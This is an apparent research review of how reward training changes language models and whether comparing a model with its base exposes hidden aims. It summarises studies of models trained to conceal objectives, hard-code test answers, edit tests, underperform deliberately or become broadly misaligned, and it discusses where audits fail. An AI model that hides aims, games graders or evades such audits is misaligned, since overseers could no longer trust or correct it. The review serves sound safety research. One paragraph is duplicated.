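In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the activations themselves. They saved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points over 600 steps of policy-gradient training on mathematics. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, because separate autoencoders would number their features differently. Feature 4974, for example, refers to the same direction at every checkpoint.

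Only about ten of the 12,288 features in layer 27, the deepest layer examined, changed substantially. Training strengthened features that respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps and mathematical formatting. It weakened features for the objects and units in a problem and for some connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

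To test whether these features matter, the researchers added the directions of the strengthened ones to the base model. They scored answers under a strict rule that required the correct answer in the trained format and a lenient rule that ignored format.

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the trained format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
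| Reward-tuned model | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but on strict accuracy these figures give 114%. Either way, the improvement is mostly in format. The differences in lenient accuracy are well within the margin of error, so the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning improved.

A second set of features does affect arithmetic. Removing it from the tuned model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features may support an ability that the base model already had, since removing features needed for arithmetic would presumably hurt either model. Removing them from the base model too and comparing the drops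 in accuracy would show whether the tuned model depends on them more.

### Whether training adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reward training extends what a language model can do. According to Du and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training makes a model produce its existing solutions more often without extending the range of problems it can solve, while *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged training can extend that range.

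Du and colleagues' results fit both views in part. They took 29 GSM8K problems that the base Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but that the trained model got right. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. Because the base model could already solve these problems some of the time, the improvement would look like sharpening under Zhang and Liu's labels for image skills.

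Worked examples in the prompt can also replace much of the training.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Reward-tuned, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Reward-tuned, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, the examples gave the base model 97% of the improvement that training did, but on the harder MATH-500 they gave only 36%. Reward training may therefore look like no more than good prompting on an easy benchmark, even though it does more on difficult problems.

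Longer training improves more than format. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model gave more correct answers, but the base model may already have been able to produce them all. Checking this would require many attempts per problem from the base model.

Zhang and Liu point out that both sides of this debate measured each benchmark as a whole. In SD3.5-M, that would have hidden the difference between spatial relations, where training unlocked prompts, and single objects, where almost none were left to unlock. Mathematics benchmarks also mix several skills, so counting successes by skill and by the base model's success rate might show that Yue and colleagues and *ProRL* are each right about different problems.

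### One decisive layer?

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury argues that a single middle layer accounts for most of what preference tuning changes. The experiments compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, raised the probability of the preferred answers most when the replaced layer was near the middle. Chaudhury then fit a sparse regression to predict the effect from how far each layer's activations had moved, and only layer 8 of the 16 remained as a predictor.

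The regression is weak evidence that any one layer is decisive. Its coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, so a larger movement there predicted a smaller improvement. Neighbouring layers also tend to move together, and this kind of regression often keeps one of several related measurements and discards the rest. With only 80 pairs, it could easily select a different layer on another sample.

The replacement results are also hard to interpret. As explained earlier, replacing all the activations at the final layer should reproduce the tuned model's predictions almost completely. If late replacements did little, the tuned model may have favoured the preferred answers only slightly more than the base model did, or the replacement may have covered only some of the activations. The paper also says the tuned model was made by supervised fine-tuning, but a figure labels it as preference-tuned, so it is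 unclear from these results what reward training in particular does to a layer.

Du and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest changes near the output. The largest shift in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Late activations also reflect earlier changes, so this does not mean that training mainly changed the late weights. Sinii and colleagues' single-layer vectors are more informative about where a change can produce the gain. For mathematics in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a change at almost any layer before the last few can do so.

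### The first words of an answer

Safety training changed the predictions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They ran the original and safety-trained versions of each model over the same harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and compared their predictions at every token.

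The researchers showed how much those first tokens can affect the rest of a response by making the untrained models begin with a refusal and then continue on their own.

| Opening words | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| None, safety-trained version | 0% | 2.1% |

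When a response opens with the longest refusal, the untrained models reach about the same rate as the trained ones, because they have already learned how such sentences normally continue. Changing the opening words is therefore enough to produce that rate. The result doesn't show that reward training alone concentrates the change in those words, since safety training usually combines supervised examples with preference or reward training.

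Qi and colleagues suggest that the effect stays near the beginning because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes the harmful continuation during training, which leaves nothing there for the reward to correct. Different training can extend the effect to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a method that introduces the training examples in stages. Across three models, the staged method raised the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers from 3.3 to 9.0.

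Opening words also affect accuracy in mathematics. The last-layer vector in Sinii and colleagues' Qwen model mainly makes the first token more likely to be "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's effect. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the benefit was smaller. But the last-layer vector produces only about half of Qwen's full gain, and vectors in the middle layers do considerably better, so the opening word is only part of what training changes.

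### How far the comparison with image generators holds

Early tokens in a language model, like early denoising steps in an image generator, shape what follows. Opening with a refusal makes a harmful continuation unlikely, and the layout set in early denoising steps limits what later steps can produce. In both kinds of model, policy-gradient training usually assigns the same credit to every token or step in a sample.

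Qi and colleagues' explanation may apply to images too. Once the early steps produce good layouts, few bad layouts reach the later steps in training, so the model has little chance to learn to repair them there. This would fit the small gain from using tuned weights or steering vectors only late in sampling. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty also restricts late changes more than early ones, whereas the usual penalty for language models applies the same rule at every token. Changes in language models can therefore be concentrated at the start of an answer without a penalty that favors early changes.

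The resemblance has limits. Each denoising step updates the whole image, so a later step can in principle undo an earlier one, but an image generator rarely moves an object once the layout has settled. A language model can't remove a token it has written, and every later prediction depends on that token, but the model can write that its last calculation was wrong and try again. Later tokens in long reasoning may therefore have more influence over the reward than late denoising steps have.

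Language models and image generators differ more clearly in how their randomness is set. Zhang and Liu note that a language model computes the probabilities from which it draws each token, so training can make its choices more or less random. In Flow-GRPO, a fixed schedule sets the amount of noise. If a solution needs 50 token choices and a language model gives the right token a probability of 98% each time, it completes the solution in 36% of attempts. Raising the probability to 99.5% increases this to 78%, even though the right token was already the most likely one at every step.

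A flow-matching model can't improve by narrowing its noise in this way, but it can learn to turn different starting noises into similar pictures. A language model could also learn to try more varied approaches to prompts it always fails, if that variety eventually earned a reward.

The constant-vector results are the closest match between language models and image generators, but those experiments also differ. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors directly on the reward, whereas Meral and colleagues mostly fitted theirs to models that reward training had already changed. Fitting vectors to a reward-tuned language model would show whether a constant shift can reproduce the model's behaviour and not only its score. The other image findings are harder to apply to language models, which ordinarily have no guidance passes and no separate image and text streams.

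Some generators fall between the two kinds. Janus-Pro produces pictures one token at a time, so it allows the same control over randomness as a language model. Diffusion language models fill in text over several denoising steps. Researchers could take a reward-tuned diffusion language model and switch on the tuned weights only for the early steps, then, in a separate test, only for the first positions in the answer. If most of the gain came from the early steps, whichever positions they filled in, the order in which the model makes decisions would matter more than the order of the words.

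## Whether comparison with the base exposes hacking or hidden aims in language models

Comparing a language model with its base can reveal what a short, narrow fine-tuning was about, often better than questioning the model. There is much less evidence on whether it reveals aims that arise during reward training. In the clearest tests, called blind audits, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, and auditors who don't know the aim try to find it.

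In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early blind audit of a model trained to hack its reward and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools matter. In a similar exercise, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use language-model agents as auditors.

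### Reading a narrow fine-tune from its activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong rules for baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, and six to hide a word in a guessing game. The last had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

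The method doesn't use the fine-tuning data:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of random web text.
2. Average the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.
3. Insert each average into a short prompt and record which words the model predicts.
4. Add a scaled copy of the average to the fine-tuned model while it answers 20 unrelated requests.

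When the researchers did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it generated text about high-growth stocks.

An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to guess what the fine-tuning was for, while other agents could only chat. Another language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the right general topic and 4 or 5 required specific details.

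| Information available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Each prompt went to both the original and the fine-tuned model, so the chat-only agents could also compare the two models' answers. Their lower scores show that the activations provided information that this comparison did not. The chat-only agents did well only on the guessing-game models, whose answers openly revealed what they had learned.

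The traces seem to come partly from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict them better by always being ready for baking. To test this, Minder and colleagues reset the tuned model's activations to base values along a single direction, the average difference d:

h(new) = h(tuned) + d·[d·(h(base) − h(tuned))] ÷ ‖d‖²

This made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It made two of the three better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift toward the training topic had made them worse at predicting other text.

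### An audit of 56 models

In the larger *AuditBench* test, black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did best. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from invented documents that described it and others from chats that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either supervised examples or a preference method called KTO, which also penalizes confessions. Every combination of behaviour and training methods was used, giving 56 models.

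An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Varied texts for the model to continue, written by another model | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
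| None | 35.5% |
| Steering vectors meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Having the model continue a text worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, presumably because these models had learned to write similar documents. Tools that read or changed activations helped only in some cases. On document-trained models with supervised training not to confess, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, they averaged three to four percentage points less than chat alone.

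Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but did not use it. One hidden behaviour, a form of reward hacking, was hard-coding the answers to tests for impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder found features related to input and output formats in programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

None of the activation tools in *AuditBench* compared the fine-tuned model with its base model, which may explain much of the disagreement with Minder and colleagues. A fine-tuned model's activations reflect everything it has learned. Subtracting the base model's activations leaves mostly what fine-tuning changed.

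Mixing ordinary data into the training set may also make comparison with the base less effective. When Minder and colleagues mixed false-fact documents with an equal amount of web text, none of their agents averaged more than 2 out of 5. The chat-trained *AuditBench* models also learned from an equal mix, with 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations, so the comparison might work poorly on them but well on the document-trained *AuditBench* models. Running Minder and colleagues' method on both groups would test this.

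### Features behind broad misalignment

Narrow training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's original training data, to find the features whose average activity had increased most on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. They steered the original model with 1,000 of these features and kept the ten that produced misalignment most strongly. Steering in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment in the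 fine-tuned models.

One of the ten features, which the researchers call "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. The average increase in its activation separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and in some cases revealed misalignment before sampled answers did. But the researchers already knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for and which prompts would bring it out, so this was not a blind audit.

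The result extends beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misbehavior. Fine-tuning had also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona directions before any misaligned model exists. An auditor could use these directions to decide in advance what to test for, instead of choosing a detector that fits models already known to be misaligned.

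Reward training can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect advice or insecure code, and the model became more broadly misaligned as training went on. However, training on reward hacking in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making models broadly misaligned, so a detector that looks only for a toxic persona might miss a model that has learned to hack.

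### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

A trait can become more common during training even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

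ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The first term is positive if training makes answers with the trait more probable. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If an update multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.1 and of other answers by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, and flattery rises from 50% to 55%. This would happen if flattering answers were correct slightly more often, even if the reward depended only on correctness.

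The second term covers changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for traits measured from the text alone, because the text stays the same. It may not be zero for traits measured from activations, because training can change the direction in which the model represents the trait. A detector that uses a fixed direction could then miss the trait. The researchers avoided this in their activation experiments by training only the layers after the one they measured.

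The researchers tested the equation on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each arithmetic question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model's answers. The equation closely predicted the cumulative change in this influence.

This kind of comparison needs only output probabilities, so an auditor doesn't have to search for the layer responsible. But Soubki and colleagues compared the model before and after each update. An auditor with only the base and final models may get unreliable estimates, because the probability ratios can become extreme over a full training run.

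*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that how common a behaviour is before reward training helps predict how common it becomes afterwards, although the training can change its frequency dramatically. Predictions improved when they also used the average advantage that the behaviour earns under the reward. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

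### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward training might also teach a model to work out what its grader wants and act accordingly, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward but not seeking it, because the agent had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to hard-code a test only because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

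When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore change the model's beliefs about the grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. For a second copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds

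gap = ln[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ is how often the model uses single quotation marks when it believes the grader prefers them, and p₂ is how often it uses them when it believes users do. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader prefers and what someone else prefers, because in early trials that mentioned only one authority, models assumed that the others shared its preference. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that EU law required it.

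To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right target, but on three of four coding tests the version trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly. This may be because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reward-training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly at the late checkpoint than at the early one, while its preferences between the other authorities changed little.

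One test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The gaps are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
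|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

With either belief, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than before the fine-tuning, possibly because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two rates is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

The method also detected models that had learned to hack during training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with rewards for passing software tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. In the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the use of one coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy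 graders. Without the original gpt-oss-120b, an auditor might have attributed all 86 points to the reward training.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reward training comes from a single o3 run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reward training, and found no effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may need adjusting for this model. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could have the second explanation, because they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results.

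### Signs of the grader in activations

The contrastive method involves fine-tuning the model but not reading its activations. Højmark and colleagues also summarize Anthropic's reports on its own models, where researchers did read them. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers could distinguish training tasks that were easy to hack from those that were hard to hack using the activations, and this distinction grew clearer during training. Steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

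Activations can therefore reveal something that the model's text leaves out. The steering result also suggests that the representation affects behaviour. But a model can be aware of a grader without hacking. To test such a monitor as a hacking detector, researchers would still need models known to be clean and models known to hack, as Wilhelm and colleagues had in the work described earlier.

### Why a general tendency is harder to locate

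Minder and colleagues could detect a model's baking bias using almost any text because the bias was always present. Reward-seeking, however, depends on what the model believes about its grader, so random web text may not trigger it.

Averaging can also cancel the change. Suppose training shifts an activation by +1 when the grader prefers loops in code and by −1 when it prefers a more compact style. The average change is zero, although the model now follows the grader in both situations. An auditor could instead use pairs of prompts that differ only in the grader's preference, A or B, and calculate

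[tuned(A) − base(A)] − [tuned(B) − base(B)]

In the example, this gives 1 − (−1) = 2. The subtraction also removes any change common to both prompts, such as a general preference for longer answers. None of these studies reports using this comparison to find where reward-seeking arises.

Reward training may also barely change the model's concept of a grader, because the base model was probably trained on text about tests and grading. Training could make the model use the concept more often, much as Venhoff and colleagues argue for reasoning. An auditor who looked for new features would then find none, even though the model's behaviour had changed.

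Two theoretical arguments suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that training might favour a goal that applies in every context because it can reinforce that goal more often. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are varied enough. If these arguments are right, reward-seeking is most likely after the kind of broad training that tends to leave only faint average differences in activations.

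If these arguments are right, reward-seeking is most likely after the kind of broad training that tends to leave only small average differences in activations.

### Are planted aims a fair test?

Planted aims may be unusually easy to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge about *AuditBench*, whose models learned each behaviour from material made to teach it. The Redwood models partly address this concern, because they learned to edit tests from the reward alone and the contrastive method still detected a difference. But they hacked extensively, and the method has not been tested on models that hack only occasionally.

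Long training on mixed data is a more serious problem. When Minder and colleagues added only 4,000 pieces of ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents, the traces weakened considerably. This was partly because the models learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. But the other two models kept more of their false beliefs while the traces faded, so weaker learning cannot fully explain the change. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

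Earlier broad training is less of an obstacle. Minder and colleagues also compared some of their models with the version from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both chat training and the later false-fact training. The agents did about as well as they had when the difference excluded chat training. An auditor with only an early base model may therefore still be able to identify a narrow final stage of training, but probably not an aim learned gradually alongside many others.

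Average differences could also miss the change that matters, as they did for the image model tuned on OCR accuracy, where adding them reproduced only about a fifth of the gain. But Minder and colleagues' auditors needed only clues about what the training involved. A hint of baking, for example, is enough to suggest the next question, even if adding the average difference would not reproduce the model's new beliefs.

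Wang and colleagues partly dealt with the problem by testing features through steering. But they steered only with features whose average activity had increased, so they could have missed a feature that became less active overall or active at different times. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened safety features, which suggests that auditors should also examine decreases.

### What carries over from image models

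Some of the methods and findings for image generators have close counterparts in these language-model studies, but others remain conjecture.

| Image-model method or finding | Closest language-model evidence | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs before examining activations | Black-box tools did best in *AuditBench* | Supported, though those tools did not use the base |
| Add the difference to neutral prompts | Steered answers revealed narrow training topics | Yes for narrow fine-tuning; untested for reward training |
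| A constant shift can produce unwanted changes | Single features caused or suppressed misalignment | Yes |
| Fitted vectors work better than averages | No blind audit compared the two | Conjecture |
| Reward gain and side effects can share the same vectors | Unrewarded traits can spread with the reward | Partly; the studies did not test for shared vectors |
| The location of a change might separate hacked from clean models | Activations contained signs of a grader | Conjecture |

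The first two rows support the order of the image audit proposed earlier. But neutral prompts probably have the same weakness for language models as for an image model tuned on OCR accuracy, because a language model that seeks reward may show little sign of it until a task suggests what its grader rewards.

The Redwood models would be good for testing whether fitted vectors help auditors. Researchers could fit constant vectors to each hacking model's next-token predictions and, separately, average its activation differences from the original model. One group of auditing agents could then receive the fitted vectors, a second the averaged differences, and a third could only chat with both models. To measure false alarms, the experiment would also need models trained on the same coding tasks but unable to edit the tests.
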